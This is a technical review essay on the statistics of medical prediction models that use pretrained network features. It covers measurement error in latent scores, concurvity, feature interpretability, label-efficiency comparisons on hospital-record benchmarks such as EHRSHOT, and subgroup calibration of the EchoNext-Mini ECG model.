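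The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial score that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, gives some support to each side. Abgrall and colleagues cite it as an opaque score that works. However, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports that in 100 patients the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with blood pressure measured at the same moment. Because of how the training data were selected, the model had mostly learned to predict low pressure from current pressure. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) notes that randomised trials found less hypotension with the index, so it may still help patients. But a doctor who treats the index and the current pressure as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

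Researchers discovered this by comparing the index with another measurement, without examining the model's internals. A user therefore does not need a full account of how a score arises, provided that someone has checked what it measures. Laboratory tests are accepted on the basis of such checks, but many latent predictors have not had them.

### What a coefficient on a score means

Suppose atrial fibrillation raises the probability of heart disease from 0.1 to 0.4, an effect of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) Let $B$ be 1 for patients with atrial fibrillation and 0 for the rest, and let $Y$ be 1 for patients with heart disease. The score $p$ is exactly the probability of atrial fibrillation given the trace $X$. If the trace reveals nothing else about heart disease once $B$ is known, then

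$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = 0.1 + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[B \mid X] = 0.1 + 0.3p$$

A linear regression on $p$ therefore recovers the effect of 0.3, even if the network's predictions are often uncertain. Statisticians call this kind of inaccuracy Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the score and the error averages zero at every score.

Now suppose the network outputs $s = 0.3 + 0.5p$. Then $p = 2s - 0.6$, and substituting this gives

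$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = 0.1 + 0.3(2s - 0.6) = -0.08 + 0.6s$$

The effect of 0.3 now appears as 0.6. The predictions are the same as before, so accuracy gives no warning.

The general formula follows from splitting the covariance of $Y$ and $s$ into a part between patients with and without the concept and a part within each group. If $D$ is the gap in the average outcome between the two groups, the coefficient is

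$$D\,\frac{\text{Cov}(B,s)}{\text{Var}(s)} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Y,s \mid B)]}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

The fraction after $D$ is 1 for a calibrated probability, 2 for the squeezed score, and below 1 for a yes-or-no answer with occasional errors. Suppose a language model gives the wrong answer for 10% of the texts that contain the concept and 10% of those that don't. If half of the texts contain the concept, the fraction is 0.8 and an effect of 0.3 appears as 0.24. If only a tenth contain it, half of the model's yes answers are wrong and the same effect appears as about 0.15.

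The last term is the bias that arises when the input carries other information about the outcome. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for calibrated scores, this bias is the only error in the coefficient as an estimate of $D$. Suppose half of the patients have $p = 0.2$ and half have $p = 0.8$, and the high-scoring traces also come from patients with weaker hearts, which adds 0.1 to their risk whether or not they have atrial fibrillation. The average risk is then 0.16 in the low-scoring half and 0.44 in the high-scoring half, so the coefficient is 0.28/0.6, or 0.47. The actual gap in average risk between patients with and without atrial fibrillation is 0.36, so the bias is 0.11. The effect of atrial fibrillation itself is still 0.3. Leakage can produce the same kind of bias in concept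 bottleneck models.

*Audit Disparities*, a study of racial differences in American tax audits, shows how a predicted variable can carry information about other variables. Tax records don't contain race, so the study estimates each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and addresses. Among Black Americans, people with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and income may affect the chance of an audit. A regression of audits on the estimated probability could therefore attribute part of the effect of income to race.

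Avoiding regression doesn't solve the problem. A common alternative is to weight people by their probabilities, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as eight-tenths of a member of the group. In the original example, regression recovers the effect of 0.3, but weighting with the same two scores would give 0.11. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on voters in North Carolina, whose race is on record. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1, even though the predictions of race were generally accurate and well calibrated.

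Elzayn and colleagues show that the true gap lies between two biased estimates, the weighted estimate and the regression coefficient, if two conditions hold on average. The outcome must rise with the score among people with the same true value, and it must be higher for people with the trait than for others with the same score. In the example with weaker hearts, the limits are 0.17 and 0.47. Checking the conditions takes a small sample with true labels.

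### Calibration depends on the rest of the model

Even a calibrated score may be wrong for a particular regression. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, explain that the step that estimates the unknown variable has to use the same additional covariates as the outcome model. They examined how potassium intake relates to high blood pressure in a study of Hispanic adults, estimating intake from several variables, including dietary supplement use. When the outcome model also included supplement use, a 20% higher intake was associated with 0.76 times the odds of high blood pressure. When the outcome model left it out, the odds ratio was 0.90 and no longer statistically significant.

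A hybrid that combines ECG scores with age has a similar problem. If atrial fibrillation is more common in older patients than their traces suggest, a score based on the trace alone is too low for them, and the age coefficient includes part of the effect of atrial fibrillation. The result that is exact for linear regression is also only approximate for logistic regression. Boe and colleagues say the remaining bias is small when the outcome is rare, the effect is modest or the measurement error is small.

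Ordinary confidence intervals don't reveal these errors. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) show that when measurement error and sampling error are of similar size in a large sample, the intervals have the right width but the wrong centre. They used a highly accurate classifier based on a language model to mark which advertised jobs allowed remote work, then estimated how remote work relates to wages in each occupation. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

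The correction uses a human-labeled sample, which can be much smaller than the full data set, to estimate how often the classifier gives false positives. Some corrections assume a linear relation between score and truth. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) warns that this assumption holds only approximately for a binary concept, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

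### Concurvity

Using several scores in one model creates a further difficulty, concurvity, even if each score is accurate. Concurvity means that a function of one input nearly equals a sum of functions of the others, which Zhang and colleagues write as $h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$. A modeller could then add any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for $x_i$ and subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the curve for $x_j$, and the predictions would hardly change.

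For instance, let $a$ be a score for irregular rhythm and $b$ a score for atrial fibrillation, and suppose $b = a^2$ for every patient in the training data. Three additive models then fit equally well.

| Curve for irregular rhythm | Curve for atrial fibrillation | Total at $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$ | Total at $a = 1$, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | 0.75 | 1 |
| $a + a^2$ | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| $a - a^2$ | $2b$ | 0.75 | 0 |

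In the bottom row, the curve for irregular rhythm rises until the score is 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so a reader might conclude that a very irregular rhythm is harmless. In the last column, the three models disagree completely about a patient unlike any in the training data.

Scores from one network can be more closely related to each other than the concepts they are named after are, because the network may use other concepts to infer one that is hard to see.

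In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, two sets of inputs predicted the outcome almost equally well. Only the fifth input affected the outcome directly, but it was the square of the third plus a little noise, so a model with the third input could approximate the effect with a suitable curve. Some researchers add a penalty for correlated curves, but if two inputs are identical, the penalty only forces a choice between them, and that choice is arbitrary. Curves can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing experts several models that fit about equally well.

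Another option is to read related curves together. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of average rooms and average bedrooms in housing data, which have a correlation above 0.8. The sum of their curves is well determined for the kinds of houses in the data, though neither curve is well determined on its own.

### Can people tell what a feature represents?

People have to name discovered features, so *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand the features of six image models. Two were supervised models trained on labelled images, and four were the foundation models CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. A sparse autoencoder extracted features from each. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active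 in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger supervised model scored 86. The four foundation models, which match it in size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features also fitted the images less well and varied more from person to person.

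Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on three image tasks, and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish that, because a rank correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. The correlation between segmentation accuracy and the fit of the descriptions was −0.77. The data are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong trade-off. They do show that someone choosing a feature extractor can't assume the most accurate one will have the most understandable features.

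Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, and this property had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking scores. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. A modeller who names features by looking at examples could easily be overconfident too, so the names need testing on new images.

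### Explaining by similar cases

KernelICL, the method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, needs no names for its features. It adapts TabICL, a foundation model for tables, so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\lVert h(x)-h(x_j)\rVert^2}}$$

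Here $h$ is the embedding, and training cases closer to the new case get more weight. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two had the disease, the predicted probability is 0.8. A doctor can look up those patients and judge whether the comparison is fair.

On 55 tables, this version of KernelICL was 82.87% accurate, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model. But the weights are usually spread over far more than three cases. The paper measures this spread by perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i)$, which equals $k$ when $k$ cases share the weight equally. The average perplexity was about 29% of the training set size, or some 290 cases in a table of 1,000. Using only the five nearest cases makes a prediction easy to inspect but lowers accuracy to 81.28%.

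The network still determines which cases count as similar. On a diabetes data set, the neighbours KernelICL selected were unusually close in blood glucose and body mass index, two established risk factors, which is reassuring. But the distance is computed from 512 unnamed numbers, so a doctor can see which patients the model used but not why they counted as similar. An additive model shows what each score contributes, but not which past patients support the curve.

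### Why a curve is not a causal effect

A shape function describes how predictions differ between cases with different scores, but not what would happen if someone changed what the score measures. Abgrall and colleagues mention an intensive care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. Cancelling the visits would not prevent deaths, and the predictions would become less accurate if the hospital's customs changed.

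Controlling for more variables doesn't necessarily turn an association into an estimate of a causal effect. Boe and colleagues point out that if a model includes a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts, the coefficient for the cause leaves out the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. If high blood pressure damages the heart partly by thickening its wall, a model with a score for wall thickness will understate the total harm from high blood pressure. It is hard to rule out that a latent predictor captures a mediator, because a score named after one finding may also respond to that finding's consequences elsewhere in the trace.

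In the heart-disease model, the outcome can also cause the input. A leaking valve can stretch the upper chambers of the heart and cause atrial fibrillation. Treatment that restores a normal rhythm would then lower the score and the predicted risk, but the valve would still leak.

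## How data efficiency is measured

Researchers often recommend hybrids for tasks with few labelled examples, on the grounds that a regression with few inputs has few coefficients to estimate. For least squares, the cost of estimating the coefficients from limited data is approximately

$$\text{excess error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict. The excess error is the average squared error on new cases minus that of the best possible linear model on the same features. With a noise variance of 1, 70 named scores and a 768-number embedding compare as follows.

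| Labels | 70 named scores | 768-number embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | No unique solution |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.15 |

With 500 labels, a model fitted on the embedding has more coefficients than training examples, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly and the formula no longer applies. By this calculation, the named scores do about as well with 500 labels as the embedding does with 5,000.

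However, the 70 scores may lack information that the embedding contains. If this adds 0.10 to their error regardless of the number of labels, the scores still have a lower error than the embedding with 5,000 labels (0.114 versus 0.154), but a higher one with 20,000 (0.104 versus 0.038). The curves cross at about 7,000 labels. Missing information may explain why the heart-disease model gained almost nothing from its last 20% of training data.

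The formula also exaggerates the embedding's handicap, because hardly anyone fits 768 coefficients without a penalty. Under ridge regression, the effective number of features is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}$$

where $s_j$ is the variance of the embedding along its $j$th principal direction and $\lambda$ is the penalty per example. If 12 directions have a variance of 1, the other 756 have a variance of 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the effective number is about 18. The noise then adds at most 0.04 to the error with 500 labels, though the penalty also loses any signal in the weak directions. This may be why sparse autoencoder features gave no average gain over plain probes even when labels were scarce.

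### What each comparison isolates

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of labeled training examples. If a hybrid's curve rises faster than a rival's, the cause could be the pretraining, the names or the additive form, and testing each explanation requires a separate comparison.

| Claim | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining saves labels | Network design and final layer | Pretrained weights, or the same network trained from scratch |
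| Naming saves labels | Pretrained network and final layer | Named scores, or the network's unnamed embedding |
| Additivity saves labels | Pretrained features | An additive final layer, or an opaque one such as boosted trees |
| The hybrid is worth using | Task and patients | The hybrid, or the strongest simple rival |

If a network was trained on cardiologists' labels to produce named scores, those scores should be compared with the network's embedding after that training. Otherwise, the effect of the labels is mistaken for an effect of naming.

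A fair curve also requires testing every rival model at every sample size, with several random draws of training examples at each size. In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025), for example, the rival's C-index, a version of AUROC for the timing of events, fell from 0.546 with 100 training examples to 0.527 with 1,000. Ten times as many labels should not make a model worse, so chance or a badly chosen penalty probably accounts for part of the reported 10% advantage over the rival at 1,000 examples.

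### EHRSHOT

Hospital records are a good test case because researchers have repeatedly used them to compare pretrained networks with simple counts. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) provides the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients, covering diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, with 15 prediction tasks. It also includes CLMBR-T-base, a network with 141 million weights trained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million patients from the same institution.

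Wornow and colleagues froze a network pretrained to predict the next code in a medical record, then fitted a logistic regression to its 768-number embedding. They compared this with boosted trees, small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, fitted to counts of the codes in each record. With up to 64 positive and 64 negative examples, the embedding had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks. With more examples, the counts gave better predictions of new diagnoses. Wornow and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next code prepares a network poorly for predicting an outcome up to a year away, and that a few telltale codes may be enough to predict some diagnoses.

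This comparison changes both the features and the final layer at once. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) also reports a logistic regression on the counts, fitted to all the training data. On three outcomes of hospital stays, such as readmission, its average AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.824 for the embedding. On new diagnoses, the counts did better, with an average of 0.749 compared with 0.707. However, about four fifths of that difference comes from coeliac disease, which has only 13 positive patients in the test set.

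The number of labels can also differ greatly from the number of people. For chest X-ray findings, EHRSHOT has 7,481 training labels from 251 patients. If each patient contributes $m$ labels with a correlation of $\rho$, then for estimating an average, $n$ labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 7,481 labels would be worth fewer than 500. A curve that draws labels at random, without regard to the patient, therefore makes a task look more data-hungry than it is.

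Positive and negative labels aren't interchangeable either. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports that a logistic regression predicting lupus had an AUPRC of 0.019 with 128 examples per class and 0.093 with all the training data. EHRSHOT has only 104 positive training labels for lupus, so under its sampling rules the 128-per-class sample included all of them, some twice, and the full training set added only negative labels. The test set has only 19 positive patients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

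### The same network at two other hospitals

In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) applied the Stanford network to records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and MIMIC-IV, a public collection of intensive-care and emergency records from Boston. They predicted eight outcomes, used one admission per patient and drew each small sample 20 times. Positive cases made up half of each sample where there were enough of them. They also tested a version that they had pretrained further on each hospital's own unlabelled records. The table gives average AUROCs.

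| Labels | SickKids, embedding | SickKids, further pretrained | SickKids, trees on counts | MIMIC, embedding | MIMIC, further pretrained | MIMIC, trees on counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.586 | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.567 |
| 64 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.704 | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.648 |
| 128 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.710 |
| 512 | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.768 | 0.803 | 0.766 |
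| 1,024 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.775 |
| All | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.807 |

Guo and colleagues report that the embedding was 13% better than the trees on average when labels were few. The largest gaps may be partly due to the software's settings. At SickKids, the trees improved by only 0.013 between 8 and 32 labels, then by 0.118 between 32 and 64, and MIMIC shows a similar jump. Adding labels doesn't usually improve performance so abruptly, so a setting such as the minimum number of examples per branch may have limited what the trees could learn from the smallest samples. A logistic regression on the counts would have been a useful check.

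A label-efficiency ratio can summarize such curves. It is the number of labels the rival needs divided by the number the pretrained model needs to reach the same score. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* found ratios of up to 9 on the EchoNext traces. At SickKids, the embedding with 64 labels slightly beats the trees with 512, a ratio of about 8. At MIMIC, the trees with 512 labels match the embedding with 256, a ratio of 2. With 1,024 labels, the trees score higher than the embedding at any of the small sample sizes, so the ratio is below 1. A ratio means little unless researchers also report the score at which they measured it.

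With 128 labels, which Guo and colleagues point out is less than 1% of the training examples, the further-pretrained network came within 0.01 of the trees trained on all of them. But they chose each model's settings on the full validation set, which at SickKids contains up to about 5,700 more labelled admissions. Wornow and colleagues were stricter and limited the validation set to the size of the training sample.

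The size of a balanced sample also understates how many patients must be labelled to find enough positive cases. Only 92 of the 37,960 SickKids patients had hyponatraemia (very low blood sodium), so the training set contained about 64 of them, and a balanced sample of 128 would use nearly all of these. If a doctor had to label patients by reading charts, finding 64 cases would have taken about 26,000 charts. Here the labels come from laboratory results, so nobody has to read charts, but a small hospital still wouldn't have 64 cases.

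### Stronger rivals in 2025

Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, kept each outcome's natural frequency. They pretrained six networks on Columbia University's hospital records and fitted logistic regressions to the embeddings using 100 to 100,000 labels. For each of 14 outcomes, they compared the results with the best of four baseline models, which were logistic regressions and boosted trees fitted to two sets of simple features.

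With few labels, the best network usually beat the best rival, and the gap often shrank as labels were added. With 100,000 labels, the rival's average rank by AUROC was 3.57 out of seven, ahead of four of the six networks. MOTOR, a network that learns to predict the time until each of thousands of codes appears, was the clear winner. Comparing the best of six networks with the best of four rivals gives the networks more chances to come out ahead by luck.

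The networks had little advantage on ischaemic stroke and a form of leukaemia, each of which affected less than 1% of patients. Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that pretraining fails to capture rare conditions. A simpler explanation at the smallest sample size is that a random sample of 100 patients has a 61% chance of containing no cases of a condition that affects 0.5% of patients. But a lack of cases can't explain why fine-tuning with 100,000 labels failed to help two of three networks on stroke, so the pretraining explanation may still be right.

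A network pretrained at Stanford did worse than simple baselines when tested at Columbia. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but they tested a different network against weaker baselines. The records also differ, averaging 118 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, used EHRSHOT again. They grouped diagnosis and drug codes into 388 broad categories and counted each category over the past year and over the time before that. When they used only each patient's earliest label, the counts had a higher AUROC than the Stanford embedding on seven of eight outcomes. For pancreatic cancer, the AUROC was 0.917 with the counts and 0.859 with the embedding. The 776 counts were almost the same number of features as in the embedding, so a smaller feature set doesn't explain their higher AUROCs.

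Gao and colleagues used boosted trees and TabPFN as final layers. For some outcomes, the choice between them mattered more than the choice of features. For transfer to intensive care, the embedding scored 0.746 with the trees and 0.825 with TabPFN, while the counts scored 0.844 at best. Trees suit counts of named diagnoses better than an embedding with arbitrary axes. Gao and colleagues did not try logistic regression, which Wornow and colleagues had used as the final layer with this embedding.

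Other studies favour the pretrained networks. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a network with 2.4 billion weights predicted lung cancer with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.873 for the better of two boosted-tree models. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* found that pretrained networks predicted cancer better three years ahead than boosted trees using only diagnoses did one year ahead. When the trees also used drugs, procedures and demographics, MOTOR was the only pretrained network that outperformed them, and only for some cancers. These results show how accurate the models were, but not how many labels they needed to reach that accuracy.

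### A frozen network in intensive care

*SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair design. The study used the first 24 hours of 207,515 intensive-care stays from two American databases, kept all of a patient's stays in the same data split and ran every main comparison five times. Its most successful pretraining method hides some hours of a record and trains a small network to reconstruct them. The table gives the AUPRC on the pooled data with all labels.

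| Outcome | Frozen network, logistic regression | Fine-tuned network | Same network from scratch | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the next 24 hours | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.389 | 0.374 |
| Death in hospital | 0.470 | 0.531 | 0.518 | 0.525 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.451 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The frozen network does worst on every outcome. It outputs only 64 numbers, and the training set has about 145,000 stays, so the error from estimating 64 coefficients is negligible. The embedding must either lack information or hold it in a form that a linear model can't use.

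At predicting death in hospital, the fine-tuned network beat the same network trained from scratch at every sample size. With 1% of the labels, or roughly 1,450 stays, it led by 0.033. This comparison isolates the effect of pretraining, but it doesn't show that a hospital with 1,450 labelled stays should use the network, because Ill and colleagues ran the boosted trees only with all the labels, as they acknowledge.

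The first logistic regressions had also stopped training too early. Refitting them properly raised the AUPRC in 132 of 135 runs, by 0.017 on average. Stopping the regression too early can make good features look poor, particularly for rare outcomes.

### Labels spent before the curve begins

The strongest few-label results on EHRSHOT come from language-model summaries of patient records. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, GPT-5 mini summarized each record for the prediction task, a frozen text network embedded the summary, and a logistic regression made the prediction. With ten examples per class, summaries with an assessment of the patient's risk gave an average AUROC of 0.701, while the Stanford network, the counts and an embedding of the unsummarized record all scored about 0.60. With all the data, the summaries scored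 0.772 and the Stanford network scored 0.725.

The unsummarized record went through the same text network and the same kind of regression, so the improvement comes from the summary. Removing the interpretive phrases lowered performance noticeably when labels were scarce but hardly at all with the full data. Enough labels can therefore largely replace the language model's judgement. A doctor can read the summary, but the regression's coefficients apply to unnamed coordinates in the text network's output.

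In another version, the language model filled in a standard template for every patient, which gave an AUROC of 0.649 with ten examples per class. The model had written a single template for each task using 40 labelled patients, so the result plotted at 20 labels may depend on as many as 60. A template written without any examples performed worse but still beat the older methods.

The Stanford network's pretraining data also contain hidden labels. The records show which patients went to intensive care, so learning to predict the next code partly trained the network for one of the EHRSHOT tasks. With all the data, it was the best method on the group of outcomes that includes intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.818 compared with 0.802 for the summaries.

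Pretraining data can also include records from the test patients. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) included these patients' records only from before a cut-off date. They argue that this is realistic because a hospital will use its network on returning patients. The scores may overstate how well the network performs on patients who are new to the hospital.

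## How robustness across subgroups is measured

A single score for a whole test set can hide poor performance in part of the population. Researchers check for this in at least four ways, and a model can pass one check and fail another. Suppose a hospital tests a model on two groups of eight patients, half of whom have a disease, and flags everyone who scores at least 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

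| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of sick patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Missed cases | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 62.5% |

The two groups have the same AUROC because, in each, the sick patient scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. But group B's scores are too low, averaging 0.31 when half its patients are sick, so the shared cut-off misses three times as many sick patients in group B as in the other group.

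Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 62.5%. It depends on how researchers define the groups. Studies of shortcuts usually also divide each group by outcome, which would make the sick patients in group B the worst group, with an accuracy of 25%.

Better calibration would help group B, but it does not generally equalize the share of cases missed across groups. Suppose every score is a correct probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. If half of a group scores 0.8, a cut-off of 0.5 misses 20% of its cases. If only a tenth of the group scores 0.8, the same cut-off misses 69%, because most of its cases are among the many patients who score 0.2.

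The 16-subgroup comparison for the additive heart-disease model reports only AUROC and AUPRC, which both depend on ranking, so it could not reveal a problem like group B's. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07 by age and race, but larger gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false-positive rates.

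A gap between the best and worst groups also includes noise. For each model and X-ray finding, Kim and colleagues subtracted the lowest AUROC among four racial groups from the highest, and the difference averaged 0.069. Yet each group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767, so the models did not perform consistently badly on any group. They accepted groups with as few as 30 images. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the best and worst will differ by about 0.06 on average by chance alone.

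### A fuller test of EchoNext-Mini

Otabor and colleagues give a good example of subgroup testing in their September 2026 validation of EchoNext-Mini, the opaque network that was compared with the additive model under the name Columbia mini model. Their results are for this network, not the additive model. They applied the network without retraining to 45,878 patients in Boston, and its AUROC for structural heart disease fell from 0.820 on its original test set to 0.790.

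| Patients | Number | With disease | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 | 0.91 |
| 65–79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 | 0.84 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 | 0.79 |
| Women | 22,309 | 42.7% | 0.801 | 0.97 |
| Men | 23,569 | 51.4% | 0.778 | 0.89 |

The AUROC within each of the three age groups is lower than the overall AUROC of 0.790. The overall figure includes many easy comparisons between older sick patients and younger healthy ones, and age is one of the network's inputs. Within an age group, the network has to rely more on the trace.

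The calibration slope comes from a regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too spread out. Among patients aged 80 and over, the slope is about 0.79, so a difference of 1 in predicted log-odds corresponds to an actual difference of about 0.79.

Otabor and colleagues found no large differences in AUROC by race or ethnicity (0.778 to 0.806). They attribute the decline in AUROC with age to a different mix of patients, because a higher frequency of disease does not by itself lower AUROC. Their subgroup table omits missed-case rates and average predicted risks, so a hospital that wants one cut-off for all ages would have to calculate them.

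Missing diagnoses can distort comparisons between subgroups. When an echocardiogram report gave no grade for aortic regurgitation (a leaking aortic valve), Otabor and colleagues counted the patient as healthy, as EchoNext's developers had done. The AUROC for this condition was 0.730 with all patients and 0.634 with only those who had a grade, and they treat the two figures as bounds. If doctors record a condition less often in one subgroup, the same rule could make that subgroup look healthier than it is.

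### Scores that rank well but overstate risk

EchoNext-Mini overstated the risk of all eleven abnormalities in Boston, including fluid around the heart. Its average predicted probabilities ranged from 28% to 42%, but the conditions affected only 0.6% to 22.4% of patients. The same overestimates appeared on the network's original test set, so the new hospital did not cause them. The scores still tended to rank patients with a condition above those without it, with AUROCs from 0.679 to 0.837.

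Otabor and colleagues corrected the scores without any diagnoses from Boston. If $\pi$ is a condition's frequency in the published training data and $p$ is the network's score, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For a condition with a frequency of 5%, the last term is −2.94, so a score of 0.40 becomes 0.034 and a score of 0.50 becomes 5%. This correction is right for a model that behaves as if half of all patients had each condition.

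On the original test set, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequency from 0.251 to 0.014. In Boston, the largest remaining gap for any condition was 0.057, which can still be large relative to the frequency of a rare condition. After the correction, the average prediction for right ventricular dysfunction was about 11%, although only 5.8% of patients had it.

In a hybrid that takes such scores as inputs, the curves would compensate for the inflation but doctors would misread them, so the modeller should correct the scores before fitting. Correcting them afterwards, without refitting, would make the predictions worse. If the hybrid multiplies the log-odds for a condition by 0.5, lowering those log-odds by 2.94 would lower every patient's total log-odds by 1.47, and a predicted risk of 0.50 would fall to 0.19.

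A shared curve cannot correct a score that is too low in only one group. Two patients with the same score get the same contribution from the curve, even if that score corresponds to a 10% risk in one patient's group and a 30% risk in the other's. A separate term for the group can offset a constant error, but correcting an error that varies with the score requires an interaction between the score and the group.

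### What a frozen extractor passes on

A frozen extractor can pass on group differences in two ways. Its features may represent a disease less accurately in some patients, which limits the accuracy of every final layer that uses them. The features may also encode which group a patient belongs to, so the final layer can use group membership as a shortcut.

There is a lot of evidence that medical image embeddings reveal demographic traits. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted linear probes to the frozen embeddings of chest X-rays from 15,000 patients. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over categories for age and race.

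| Extractor | Main training images | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical, with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 was not designed for medicine, so the demographic information does not depend on medical pretraining. Beyond X-rays, *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports classifying sex from five models' embeddings with balanced accuracy between 68% and 95%. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also finds demographic information in models for eye and skin images. Race is sometimes harder to extract. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), linear probes could not classify it from some models' embeddings, but a small neural network could.

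*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that one foundation model encoded these traits more strongly than a network trained for the specific task. The foundation model's performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. Later experiments make it doubtful that the encoding causes this gap.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the final layer uses the traits that the embedding encodes. They removed a trait from the embeddings with linear regression, refitted a logistic regression for each X-ray finding, and measured the drop in AUROC.

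| Trait | AUROC for predicting the trait | Drop in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The embeddings encode sex best, but predictions of the findings barely depend on it. The predictions depend more on heart failure, which often causes visible changes such as fluid in the lungs. The strength of the association between a trait and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much performance dropped when the trait was removed from the embeddings. Removing race barely changed the racial gap in AUROC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

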